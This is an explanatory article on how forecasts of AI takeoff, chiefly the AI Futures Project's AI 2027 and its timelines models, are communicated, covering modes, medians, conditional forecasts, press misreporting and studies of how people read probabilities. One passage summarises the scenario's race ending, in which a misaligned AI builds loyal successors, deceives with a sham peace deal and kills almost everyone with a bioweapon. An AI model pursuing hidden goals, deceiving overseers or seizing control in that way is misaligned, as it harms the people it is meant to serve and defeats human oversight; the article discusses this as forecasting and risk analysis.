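# Communicating forecasts of AI takeoff: statistics, scenarios and public understanding

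## What takeoff forecasts and scenarios are

AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from roughly matching human experts, especially at AI research, to far exceeding them. Nobody has observed one, so any account of it is a forecast. Some forecasters assign probabilities to a range of possible dates and speeds. Others write a scenario, a detailed account of one way events could go.

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit founded by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published both a scenario and forecasts. The scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), starts with the clumsy AI assistants of 2025 and reaches superhuman AI in 2027. Five research supplements cover computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. Their dates are much less precise than the scenario's title. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when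 a company will have a "superhuman coder". Eli Lifland gave even odds that this would happen by 2030, with an 80% range from 2026 to beyond 2050. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumes that this coder arrives in March 2027, as it does in the scenario, and puts superintelligence at April 2028, with an 80% range from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

Press coverage mostly reported the year 2027 without the uncertainty around it. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) included the phrase "one year to go until that prophesied AGI moment". tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, a Croatian article that relayed a Guardian story, had a subheading that translates as "2027 was supposed to be that year", although its text added that the team had called 2027 the most likely year, not the only possible one. By January 2026 such coverage had led the AI Futures Project to publish a correction,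 *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), which listed the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror among outlets that had implied the group was confident about 2027.

### Takeoff and timelines

An AI timeline is a forecast of when a stated milestone will arrive. Takeoff speed is the time between two milestones. Two forecasters can agree that AI will take over all coding in 2030 and still disagree about whether superintelligence follows four months or fifteen years later. The world would have far more time to react in the slower case.

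The length of a takeoff depends on where it is measured from. Kokotajlo and Lifland's supplement measures it from when AI can do all the coding. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, uses a later starting point, when AI can do all of AI research. Those two points could be months or years apart, so "a one-year takeoff" means little unless the speaker says when it starts and ends.

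An early arrival date does not determine how fast takeoff will be. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a computer model of both timelines and takeoff speed, tends to produce fast takeoffs in the same simulations that have short timelines, partly because some of its assumptions speed up progress both before and after the milestone. Kokotajlo is not sure the link is real. He argues that if AI reaches the milestone late, companies will by then own vast amounts of computing power, which could make takeoff extremely fast. The AI Futures Project considers takeoff at least as important to forecast as timelines, and says it gets far less attention.

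### Distribution, percentile, median, mode

A forecast of when a milestone will arrive is like a hundred beads sorted into boxes, one box for each year. Each bead is one way the future could go, and it sits in the box for the year the milestone arrives. In an invented example, 5 beads sit in 2026, 14 in 2027, 12 in 2028, 10 in 2029 and 9 in 2030. The other 50 trail off thinly over the following decades, with a few in a last box marked "never".

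The whole arrangement is a probability distribution. The mode is 2027, the fullest box, though it holds only 14 of the 100 beads. The median is the fiftieth bead from the left. It is the last one in the 2030 box, so there is a 50% chance that the milestone has arrived by the end of 2030. The tenth and ninetieth beads mark the 10th and 90th percentiles, and the range between them is an 80% interval.

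The mode comes before the median here because no bead can fall before today, but some can fall very late. Real AI forecasts have this lopsided shape. Lifland's December 2025 forecast for full coding automation had its median in mid-2032, its 10th percentile five years earlier, in mid-2027, and its 90th percentile more than fifty years later, in 2085.

A conditional forecast holds only if its stated condition does. For example, it may exclude every future in which a war, a pandemic or a government slowdown held AI back. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no large catastrophe, no slowdown by governments or by the companies themselves, and no serious break in supply chains. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made their dates conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible. Most of the futures that such a condition excludes are ones in which the forecast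 milestone arrives late, so a reader who misses the condition will come away with a date that is too early.

### The milestones

The AI Futures Project avoids the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in its modelling because people define it so differently. It uses a sequence of narrower milestones instead.

| Milestone | Meaning | How the forecasters pin it down |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | AI can do all the coding at a leading AI company | The company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
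| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI can do all of AI research; the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI | Its judgement about research equals that of a staff in which every human is as skilled as the top researcher |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of today's remote jobs in the United States |
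| Superintelligence (ASI) | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional |

TED-AI is the group's working definition of AGI. The model's estimates are more reliable for lower capability levels than for higher ones. This is because it tracks AI's ability to do AI research, and the group calls the step from there to general ability "very rough".

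The superhuman coder milestone, from April 2025, is older and stricter than the AC. It required a company to be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 AI agents for every human research engineer, with each agent working 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A 2025 forecast for the superhuman coder and a 2026 forecast for the AC are therefore for different milestones.

### How a takeoff model produces a date

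The AI Futures Model of December 2025 starts from a list of inputs, including how fast AI companies' computing power will grow, how quickly the length of coding task that AI can finish is increasing, and how long a task AI must manage before it could replace a coding staff. It bases some of these estimates on data and describes the rest as "intuitive guesses". Forecasters therefore enter a range for each uncertain input. The program draws one value from each range, works out the future that follows from those values, and records the date of each milestone. It repeats this many times, and the recorded dates form a distribution. Statisticians call this method Monte Carlo simulation.

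Each run of the calculation has three stages. The first extends the trend in the length of coding tasks until it reaches the AC. The trend slows if money, chips or energy run short, and it speeds up if AI helps with the research or if each doubling of task length is easier than the last.

From the AC to the SAR, progress depends on research taste, meaning skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Coding may hardly limit progress by then, but experiments still use scarce computing power, so choosing them well matters a great deal. This stage goes quickly if AI already has good taste when coding becomes automatic, and slowly if it still has to acquire it.

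After the SAR, AI improves its own successors, and the outcome turns on whether each round of improvement takes less time than the one before. Let *T* be the time it takes AI to double its speed-up of research, and let *b* be the length of each doubling divided by the length of the previous one. If *b* is less than 1, the doublings get shorter and shorter, and even an endless series of them fits into a finite time:

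*T* + *bT* + *b*²*T* + … = *T* / (1 − *b*)

With *b* at 0.7 and a first doubling of four months, the whole series would take about thirteen months. In practice it would end sooner, at whatever limits intelligence has. If *b* is more than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and the explosion fizzles out unless more computing power sustains it. The outcome depends on how fast new ideas become harder to find and how fast AI's research taste improves.

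With Lifland's median inputs, *b* was about 1.2, so in his central case better taste alone does not produce a runaway. But *b* was below 1 in 38% of his simulations, and below 0.7, roughly the value behind *AI 2027*, in 17%. Reporting only the central case would therefore omit a more than one-in-three chance that better taste alone does produce a runaway. These figures somewhat understate the speed of takeoff because they exclude growth in computing power and further gains in coding, both of which the full model includes.

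Each forecaster adjusts the model's output for whatever the model leaves out, and the group calls the resulting forecast an "all-things-considered" view. Lifland moved his median for coding automation from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes and because a shortage of training data might slow progress. But he adjusted his takeoff forecast to be faster, raising the chance of getting from the AC to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%, because the model leaves out AI's likely help in designing and building hardware. Kokotajlo kept the model's median date but widened the spread on both sides, and for takeoff speed he drew a distribution that he said he had "just eyeballed".

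A published date from this group therefore combines trends, guesses about inputs and personal judgement, as the forecasters openly acknowledge. METR's note found that one of these guessed inputs, which governs whether successive doublings of task length get easier, could move the forecast date of the AC from 2028 to 2049. Lifland and colleagues accepted in August 2026 that this was a serious weakness, and added two other ways of estimating what the AC requires, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which they took as mildly encouraging. The agreement is mildly encouraging for the AC date, but it is little help with what happens afterwards, because the three methods feed the same model and differ only in how they set the threshold for the AC. Kokotajlo himself trusts the model less on takeoff than on timelines.

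Most other forecasts are about timelines. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the automation of every occupation, a 69-year gap between similar-sounding questions. On question platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold, members of the public post probabilities or trade on outcomes, and an aggregate of the two stood at 50% by 2030. Lifland and Jurkovic also asked a panel of three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch, whose combined median for the superhuman coder was 2033. An older family of models estimates how much computing power it would take to train human-level AI, often by comparison with the brain, and then estimates when someone will have that much. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 version had a median of 2050. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model gave 2040 when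 he built it, and GATE, from the research institute Epoch AI, gives 2034. These dates do not all refer to the same milestone, so the gaps between them do not show how far the forecasters disagree.

### Predictive and prescriptive scenarios

A scenario describes one future from start to finish. It is predictive if its authors think that future could well happen, and prescriptive if they think it should happen.

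Researchers shared short stories about AI going wrong, such as Paul Christiano's "tales of doom", before anyone tried a dated, year-by-year version. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) objected that most stories are written backwards from a chosen ending, whereas real events unfold forwards. He instead wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that took 2022 as given, and so on to 2026. He presented the result as the most realistic detailed path he could manage, but fully expected the real world to "diverge quickly" from it. Other writers followed with *AI and Leviathan*, *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* and *A History of The Future*, which the AI Futures Project names as good examples of the form.

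*AI 2027*, from April 2025, is the best-known predictive scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues say on its front page that their goal is "predictive accuracy" and that the story is not a recommendation. Their most likely year was 2027, but their medians were later. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text to make it readable, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". This means that AI moves faster in it than in about four-fifths of the futures he could imagine.

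In the scenario, AI agents improve through 2025 and 2026, especially at coding, and begin to speed up research at OpenBrain, a fictional American company a few months ahead of its rivals. In early 2027, when coding is almost fully automated, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model (the learned numbers that make it work), narrowing the company's lead. AI then designs better AI, progressing from superhuman coding to superintelligence within about a year, while the US government works more closely with OpenBrain. Staff notice signs that the AI is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its makers did not intend. An employee leaks a memo to the New York Times, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, they continue. The AI builds successors loyal to its own goals, spreads through business and government, runs a fast-growing robot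 economy, makes a sham peace deal with an equally misaligned Chinese AI, and kills almost everyone with a bioweapon in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company uses its few months' lead to switch to a safer design, and the new AI shares human goals. The United States and China make a similar deal, but only the Chinese AI is misaligned.

*AI 2027* has two endings, and its authors thought the race ending more likely. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said they wrote the second, good ending partly to work out what success would take, and partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were. He said even the good ending needs luck, because nobody in it has time to make sure the AI is safe.

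The AI Futures Project published its next large scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026 as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Axios' *First look* (2026) called it a "new prescription", and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) called it a wish list. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence until 2040. The project still predicts that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without such action. Anyone who sees only the titles *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* could easily conclude that the group had pushed its forecast back by thirteen years.

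## What a headline date leaves out

Reducing a forecast to a single year leaves out how widely the forecaster spread the probability, which event the year refers to, and what conditions the forecast depends on. Most of the confusion over *AI 2027* came from the spread, because one distribution yields several different dates and a headline usually gives only one.

### One distribution, several dates

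An invented example shows how far apart those dates can be. In April 2025, a forecaster gives a lognormal distribution for the wait until some AI milestone, meaning that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. She therefore thinks the milestone is as likely to take less than half the median wait as more than double it.

Two numbers determine the curve: the median wait, *m*, which is 4 years, and the spread, σ (sigma), which is 0.8. Together they put about two-thirds of the probability between 1.8 and 8.9 years. The usual summary dates then follow from standard formulas, where *e* is about 2.718.

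| Summary | Formula for the wait | Wait | Date | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode (peak of the curve) | *m* × *e*^(−σ²) | 2.1 years | May 2027 | 21% |
| Median | *m* | 4 years | April 2029 | 50% |
| Mean | *m* × *e*^(σ²/2) | 5.5 years | late 2030 | 66% |
| 90th percentile | *m* × *e*^(1.28σ) | 11.2 years | mid-2036 | 90% |

All four dates describe the same belief. She could tell one reporter that the most likely time is spring 2027, and another that the mean of her forecast is late 2030, without changing her mind. If the two articles appeared a few months apart, a reader would probably conclude that she had moved her forecast three years later.

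The most likely calendar year is 2027, but it has only about 17% of the probability, compared with 15% for 2028, 13% for 2026 and 12% for 2029. A forecaster who names 2027 as her most likely year therefore sees about a five in six chance that 2027 is wrong. It is also much more likely to be too early than too late, since 68% of the probability falls after 2027 and only 15% before it.

The mode is awkward to follow over time because it changes with the forecaster's confidence. If her median stays at April 2029 but she becomes less confident, so that σ rises from 0.8 to 1, the peak of her curve moves earlier, from May 2027 to September 2026. The headline "Expert now thinks AI most likely in 2026" would be accurate, even though she had only become more uncertain. If she instead becomes much more confident, with σ at 0.4, the peak moves later, to August 2028.

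The median has a different limitation, because it doesn't depend on how late the late outcomes are. She could move her 90th percentile from 2036 to 2136 without changing the median. The mean does respond to late outcomes, but if she gives even a small chance to "never", there is no mean date.

Eli Lifland explained on AXRP why real AI forecasts have long tails. AI companies are increasing their computing power and research staff at rates they cannot sustain for long, and he expects growth in both to slow a lot in the 2030s. If AI has not reached the milestone by then, further progress towards it will take more calendar time. He said his dates would be significantly earlier if he expected the present growth to continue. His forecast therefore has a cluster of probability in the next few years, while investment and computing power are growing fast, and a long tail after that.

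### What the *AI 2027* team believed

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, 2027 was the team's mode for AGI, but no published figure shows it as any member's median. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to a record the AI Futures Project compiled later. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the other team members' medians, including his own, were in the later 2020s or early 2030s.

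Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 from late 2022, and it had not changed when work on the first draft began in January 2024. In February 2025 he moved it to 2028, mainly because he was convinced by an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing. The team kept the scenario's date, partly because changing it would have meant a lot of rewriting. The finished scenario therefore described a faster case than Kokotajlo's median, although 2027 was also the single most likely year.

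That combination is consistent, and the invented forecaster has it too. Her curve peaks at the 21% mark, so 79% of her futures are slower than the peak. Alexander's description of *AI 2027* as an "80th percentile fast scenario" is close to this, although his figure was loose and her numbers are made up.

The team's model and its forecasters also gave different dates. The two versions of the April 2025 timelines model had medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder, while Lifland's median was 2030, partly because other methods gave later dates. Even leaving AGI aside, a reporter who asked for "the forecast" of the superhuman coder could have received any of these three dates.

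### Medians do not add

A takeoff forecast involves at least two waits, one until the Automated Coder (AC) and another from AC to something more capable. Adding the median lengths of these waits does not generally give the median length of the total wait, and subtracting one published median date from the other does not generally give the median length of takeoff.

Here is a second invented example, small enough to check by hand. The AC arrives in 2, 4 or 9 years. The next milestone follows 0.5, 1 or 5 years later. The three values for each wait are equally likely, and the length of one wait tells us nothing about the other. The medians are 4 years and 1 year, which add up to 5. But there are nine equally likely futures, and these are the total waits:

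| | Next step takes 0.5 years | Next step takes 1 year | Next step takes 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AC in 2 years** | 2.5 | 3 | 7 |
| **AC in 4 years** | 4.5 | 5 | 9 |
| **AC in 9 years** | 9.5 | 10 | 14 |

The median total is 7 years. Four futures are shorter (2.5, 3, 4.5 and 5 years) and four are longer (9, 9.5, 10 and 14).

The total is longer than 5 years because each wait can exceed its median by more than it can fall short of it. The next step takes half a year less than its median if it goes quickly, but four years more if it goes slowly. The wait for the AC can likewise be two years shorter than its median or five years longer. Means, unlike medians, do add up. The mean waits are 5 years and about 2.2 years, and the mean total is about 7.2 years.

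The forecaster gives a two-in-three chance that the later milestone will follow the AC within a year. A reader who sees only the headline medians, 4 years for the AC and 7 years for the later milestone, could subtract one from the other and conclude instead that the forecaster expects a three-year gap.

Lifland's real forecast has this feature, and he warned about it on AXRP. His median was around 2032 for the AC and 2035 for AGI, three years later. But his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years, because he was adding two distributions with long tails. Similarly, his median for superintelligence was about 2036, four years after the AC, but his median for the time from the AC to superintelligence was two years. He also gave about a one-in-five chance that this would take ten years or more.

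A reader who estimates the length of takeoff by subtracting one of Lifland's published dates from another will conclude that it will probably last about twice as long as Lifland thinks it will. That difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know how much time the world would have to react.

The invented example assumes that the two waits are unrelated. If they were always short together, medium together or long together, only three futures would remain, with totals of 2.5, 5 and 14 years, and the median total would equal the sum of the two medians. Lifland thinks the waits are related, but the mismatch between his three years and his 1.25 years means that they are far from perfectly correlated in his forecast.

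### A run on middle values is not a middle run

The nine-cell table also explains a technical mix-up that played a large part in the press coverage. One way to get a single date from the AI Futures Project's model is to run it once with every input set to its median. Another is to take the median date from many randomised runs.

In the table, the single run on median inputs gives 5 years (the middle cell), while the median of all nine runs is 7 years. The two methods would agree if only one input were uncertain and raising it always moved the date in the same direction, but with several uncertain inputs they may not agree. The AI Futures Project notes that its own model sometimes gives "a significantly different value" depending on which method is used.

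Figures published by the group and the press show how far a single run on median inputs can be from the median of many simulations. When the new model went online at the end of December 2025, its web page displayed by default a prediction that used Lifland's median inputs, and newspapers took a date of 2034 for superintelligence from it. Lifland's personal median for AGI, a lower bar, was January 2035. He reached it by moving the model's output about a year and a half earlier, so the median of the model's simulations for AGI must have been around the middle of 2036. The single run therefore had superintelligence arriving about two years before half of the simulations had reached AGI.

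The single run can still illustrate a typical future from a model like this, because it gives a consistent history in which every input has a reasonable value. But it doesn't give the date by which the milestone is 50% likely to have arrived.

### The press errors of January 2026

In its January 2026 correction, the AI Futures Project listed articles about the new model in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post, whose article was titled "The world has a few more years". The group complained about the suggestion that it had been confident about 2027 and about two mistakes with the numbers.

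One mistake was to compare different kinds of figures. The group said that the Guardian, the Independent, the Post and the Mirror had compared the old mode, or most likely year, of 2027 with the result of a single run of the new model on median inputs. The Post had also compared it with Kokotajlo's new medians. The other mistake, the group said, was that the same four newspapers had implied that the website's default prediction represented Kokotajlo's view, when the inputs were Lifland's.

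The size of the distortion becomes clear when like is set beside like.

| What is compared | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | two to three years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | three to four years |
| Most likely year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | one to two years |
| Old most likely year against one run of the new model | 2027 | 2034 | seven years |

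The later figures for the most likely year come from Lifland, who said on AXRP that the two forecasters' most likely years were not that different from before. He also thought Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Readers who had learned that the danger had moved to 2034 would probably not have guessed that his estimate for 2027 was still that high.

The group's complaint fits some articles better than others. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* correctly described 2027 as "the most likely year" in the original project. It then gave 2034 as the "revised prediction" for superintelligence, without mentioning that this was a different kind of number. It also reported a delay of "about" three years, but didn't explain why the two dates were seven years apart.

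The complaint against this article looks weaker on attribution. The Independent attributed 2034 to the group's modelling and never to Kokotajlo by name. It quoted him separately as saying "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty, and included his remark that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 when it published. But he was the only forecaster in the article, so readers could easily have assumed that the model's date was also his, and the article didn't explain why the two dates were four years apart.

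The Independent made another mistake that the group did not list. It presented Kokotajlo's post as an explanation of the December update, but the AI Futures Project dates the post to November, before the new model was out. Kokotajlo was describing a gradual change in his own view, whereas the new model displayed someone else's numbers.

A shorter bulletin from The Independent on the same story dropped the words "most likely" and reported that the project had "initially predicted" that AI could develop superintelligence and autonomous coding by 2027. The word "could" still leaves some room for doubt, but without "most likely", even a careful reader had no way to tell which statistic 2027 was.

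Inc's article, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), was much worse. In the version reposted by a blog, it began by claiming that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027. But in *AI 2027*, humanity dies only in the race ending, and not until 2030. The mistake may have come from the scenario's publication date, April 2025. The article also gave 2034 as Kokotajlo's new forecast for superintelligence. This looks like the same misattribution that the group found in the four newspapers, although the group listed Inc only for overconfidence.

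The mistake was still circulating in October 2026. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reported that in January Kokotajlo had revised his "median AGI timeline" from 2027 to 2034. But his median had been 2028 when the scenario appeared, and in January it was December 2030. The newspapers had compared two numbers of different kinds, which a reader might have noticed. Voss called both numbers medians, which made the comparison look sound.

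### How far the authors were to blame

The AI Futures Project accepted part of the responsibility, calling the comparison of old mode with new model output "wrong, but tricky" because it had not reported its new mode or its old medians very prominently. That description is fair. In early January, a reporter who wanted to compare medians would have had to find Kokotajlo's old figure in Alexander's launch post or in scattered remarks online, and comparing modes would have been even harder. Newspapers used the old mode and the new model output, which were the easiest numbers to find.

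On the scenario's front page, Kokotajlo and colleagues introduced the story as "our best guess" about the impact of superhuman AI, though they added that it depicted one of many possible futures. The page had no note explaining that 2027 was the mode, and that the medians were somewhat longer, until 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication. "Best guess" was an unfortunate phrase because it could mean the mode, the median or the mean, and most people have no reason to think that these differ.

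The team had disclosed the difference. Alexander subtitled his launch post in Astral Codex Ten "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and he explained both the shift in Kokotajlo's median and the decision to keep 2027. The research supplements included Lifland's later median from the start. Readers could learn from these sources that the scenario was faster than the team's median estimates, but not from the scenario's title and introduction alone.

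Lifland told AXRP that the title *AI 2027* had contributed to people's focus on the date more than the team had expected, and that some readers were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the team's median. He didn't think this was all bad, because many people had moved in the right direction, towards believing that AGI *could* come quickly. That may well be true, but anyone who took 2027 as a deadline still misunderstood the forecast.

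A label at the top left of the website identified the default prediction's inputs as Lifland's. Lifland said they were the default because he was the first author of the model. Journalists still attributed them to Kokotajlo, which Lifland put down to Kokotajlo being better known. The group has since made Kokotajlo's inputs the default. This was a sensible change, because people associated the project with Kokotajlo and a label in the corner was unlikely to correct that impression.

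The best evidence that presentation was part of the problem is probably the group's remark that, according to feedback, other people besides journalists had trouble following how its views and the model's outputs had changed. One careless reporter could explain a bad article, but when newspapers and interested readers all struggle with the same numbers, those numbers need clearer labels. Some of the errors were still entirely the press's fault. Inc invented an apocalypse in April 2027, which a table of modes and medians would not have prevented.

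### Which event?

Articles also attached the date 2034 to different milestones. The Independent and Inc gave it as the year of superintelligence, while Voss's article gave it as the year of AGI. Lifland's medians for the two are about a year apart, but the gap could be far longer if progress after AGI is slow.

The new model forecasts when AI will reach certain levels of ability, but several headlines replaced that milestone with the end of humanity. The Guardian's, as the AI Futures Project quoted it, was about an expert delaying the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The Daily Mirror promised to reveal "exactly how long is left" until humanity's end. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) had a subheading about a "Leading AI Doomsayer" rethinking the timeline for the end of humanity. The Independent correctly noted that the update gave no date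 for AI taking over.

A date for extinction would need several further forecasts. The AI would have to have goals that its makers did not intend, gain control, and then kill people instead of leaving them alone. Each step is uncertain, even to Lifland and his co-authors on *AI 2027*. On AXRP, he put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at less than 50%, and said many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. He thought keeping people alive would take very little of such an AI's resources.

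The story's date for the end of humanity has even less support. In the race ending, the AI kills people about two years after superintelligence arrives. When the interviewer asked why it took so long, Lifland said he didn't think the team felt strongly about the exact number or had thought that much about it. They imagined that the AI would wait until it had enough robots, factories and power plants to survive without people. The 2030 date is therefore a plot point, without a probability distribution like those for the AC and AGI. Headlines that moved the end of humanity from one year to another mistook the plot point for a forecast.

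Readers may misunderstand even a correctly named milestone. The AC is an event inside one company. In *AI 2027*, what the public can see often lags what the leading company's AI can do internally by at least a few months, though Lifland thought a closer race between companies would probably shrink the gap. The AC may therefore happen some time before readers notice it.

Wording can shift a forecast date by decades, even when the respondents are specialists. In the 2023 survey of AI academics by the research group AI Impacts, the date for the automation of every occupation was 69 years later than the date for machines that outperform people at every task. These dates seem inconsistent, because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. Perhaps people think of whole careers, with clients, trust and legal responsibility, when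 asked about occupations, and of items on a to-do list when asked about tasks. A headline could truthfully have announced that AI experts expect full automation in about 25 years or in about 90.

AI Impacts asked some researchers for the year by which the chance would reach a given level, and others for the chance by a given year. The second question generally produced later dates. Someone with a complete distribution in mind would answer both questions from the same curve. The invented forecaster from April 2025, for example, would give April 2029 as her 50% date and 32% as the chance by the end of 2027. Real respondents evidently don't have such a curve ready, and work out an answer when asked. Their dates depend partly on the question, which is another reason not to read a gap of a few years between two surveys as a change of opinion.

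### Under what condition?

The invented forecaster can show how far a date moves when a headline leaves out a condition. Suppose her whole curve applies only if nobody deliberately slows AI down. She separately gives a 30% chance that governments will impose a slowdown, and she thinks the milestone would then arrive after 2040.

Her overall chance of arrival by any date before 2040 is then 70% of what the curve gives. By April 2029, the median of her conditional forecast, the overall chance is 35%, and it reaches 50% in the middle of 2031. The chance that the milestone arrives during 2027 falls from 17% to 12%. "50% by 2029 if nobody slows it down" and "50% by 2031" express the same opinion, so a headline that drops the "if" from the first makes her forecast more than two years too early.

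Some conditions are easier to overlook because they sound like details of the survey method. A forecaster may give a median only for the futures in which AGI arrives before 2100, because a future without AGI has no arrival date. If she gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving by 2100, and her median for those futures is 2060, then the chance she gives to AGI by 2060 is half of that, or 35%. "Experts expect AGI by 2060" would be wrong in her case, because she thinks AGI probably won't arrive by then.

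A reader who misses either of these conditions ends up with too early a date. If a forecast assumed strict international limits on AI, a reader who missed that condition would think there was more time than the forecaster believed.

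## How people read probabilities and accelerating growth

Readers can misunderstand a correctly labelled forecast. If an expert gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030, they have to decide what the 30% refers to and how seriously to take it. They may also have to work out how far AI's abilities will grow if they double every few months. Researchers have tested how well people understand probabilities and accelerating growth, mostly using rain, elections, climate change and epidemics. None of the experiments below asked people to interpret a distribution of AI arrival dates, so applying their results to takeoff forecasts is an inference.

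### A 30% chance of what?

People see rain forecasts far more often than AI forecasts, and many still misunderstand them. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) surveyed 750 people in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens and asked what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. It offered three answers: it will rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. The third answer is correct. At least a little rain should fall on about three in ten of the days that get this forecast.

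About two-thirds of the New Yorkers correctly answered what a 30% chance of rain means, but only between a fifth and a third of people in the European cities did. The most popular answer in Europe was that it would rain for 30% of the time. Europeans most often chose the correct answer as the *least* appropriate, and one person in Milan called it "most absurd". Their preferred readings treated rain as certain and took the 30% to describe something else, such as how much of the day it would last.

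Familiarity with rain probabilities helped only a little. American media began giving them in 1965, Dutch media in 1975 and German media in the late 1980s, while Greek mass media did not give them. New Yorkers answered correctly most often, but longer exposure showed no benefit among the European cities. People who had lived with such forecasts for more of their lives were slightly more likely to answer correctly (a correlation of 0.2). Some official explanations made understanding worse. The Dutch weather institute's website explained a 10–30% chance as rain "almost nowhere", which describes how much of the area will get rain.

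An American survey from 1980 found a different mistake. Murphy and colleagues questioned 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, mostly college students. Only 3% chose the answer about time and 3% the one about area. More than half thought that the forecast was for rain anywhere in the area, when it was for rain at a given point in it. As in the later survey, people generally understood the number but misunderstood the event it referred to. The answer options in the 1980 survey were longer and more detailed, which may explain part of the difference in results.

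The confusion can matter a lot outside weather. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told patients they had a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem if they took Prozac. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many patients thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. For rain, the mistake had little effect on what people said they would do. On average, those who chose the answer about days said they would take an umbrella at a 56% chance of rain, compared with 54% for those who chose time and 51% for those who chose region.

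An AI forecast is harder to interpret than a rain forecast. A 30% chance of rain means that it rains on 30% of days like tomorrow, but there is no similar set of cases for AGI. A 30% chance of AGI by 2030 means that it arrives by then in 30 of 100 futures the forecaster considers equally likely. A reader could easily think instead that AI will do 30% of jobs by then, that it will be 30% of the way to human ability, or that 30% of experts expect AGI by 2030. Several people in New York and Berlin made the last mistake about rain, believing that three in ten meteorologists expected rain. The mistake is probably even more tempting with AI, because many published figures do come from surveys of experts.

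Gigerenzer and colleagues propose adding a sentence that explains what the percentage refers to and what it does not. AI forecasts could easily include one too. Readers would still lack the practice they get from comparing many rain forecasts with what happened, because AGI can arrive for the first time only once.

### Readers pull estimates towards 50%

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tries to avoid vagueness by giving its probability words fixed meanings. For example, "likely" means a chance of at least 66%, and "very likely" at least 90%. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested sentences containing these words on 25 samples in 24 countries, in 17 languages. Readers took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their interpretations were closer to the intended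 meaning when the numerical range appeared next to the word.

Articles about AI often use words for probability that have no agreed numerical range. A forecaster who gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving by 2027 and one who gives it 60% can both say that it "could" arrive by then. If people read AI news the way they read climate reports, they will also take an early arrival described as "unlikely" to be more probable than the forecaster meant, and one described as "very likely" to be less probable.

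Replacing the words with a number does not fully solve the problem. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, showed 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center survey panel a made-up race for the US Senate, in which one candidate shared their views. Some people saw the candidate's expected share of the vote, some saw the chance of winning, and others saw both. The researchers calculated both numbers from the same simulated polls, in which a 55% vote share corresponded to an 87% chance of winning. The averages for that race were:

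| What people saw | Vote share they expected | Chance of winning they reported |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw an 87% chance of winning expected a landslide, although the polls pointed to a fairly close race. Yet they put the chance of winning at only about 70%. Across all versions of the survey, 38% of people gave the same number for the vote share and the chance of winning. About one in twelve of those who saw only a chance of winning gave a vote share within a point of that number, compared with about one in fifty of those who saw both numbers. Adding a margin of error to the vote share made no difference.

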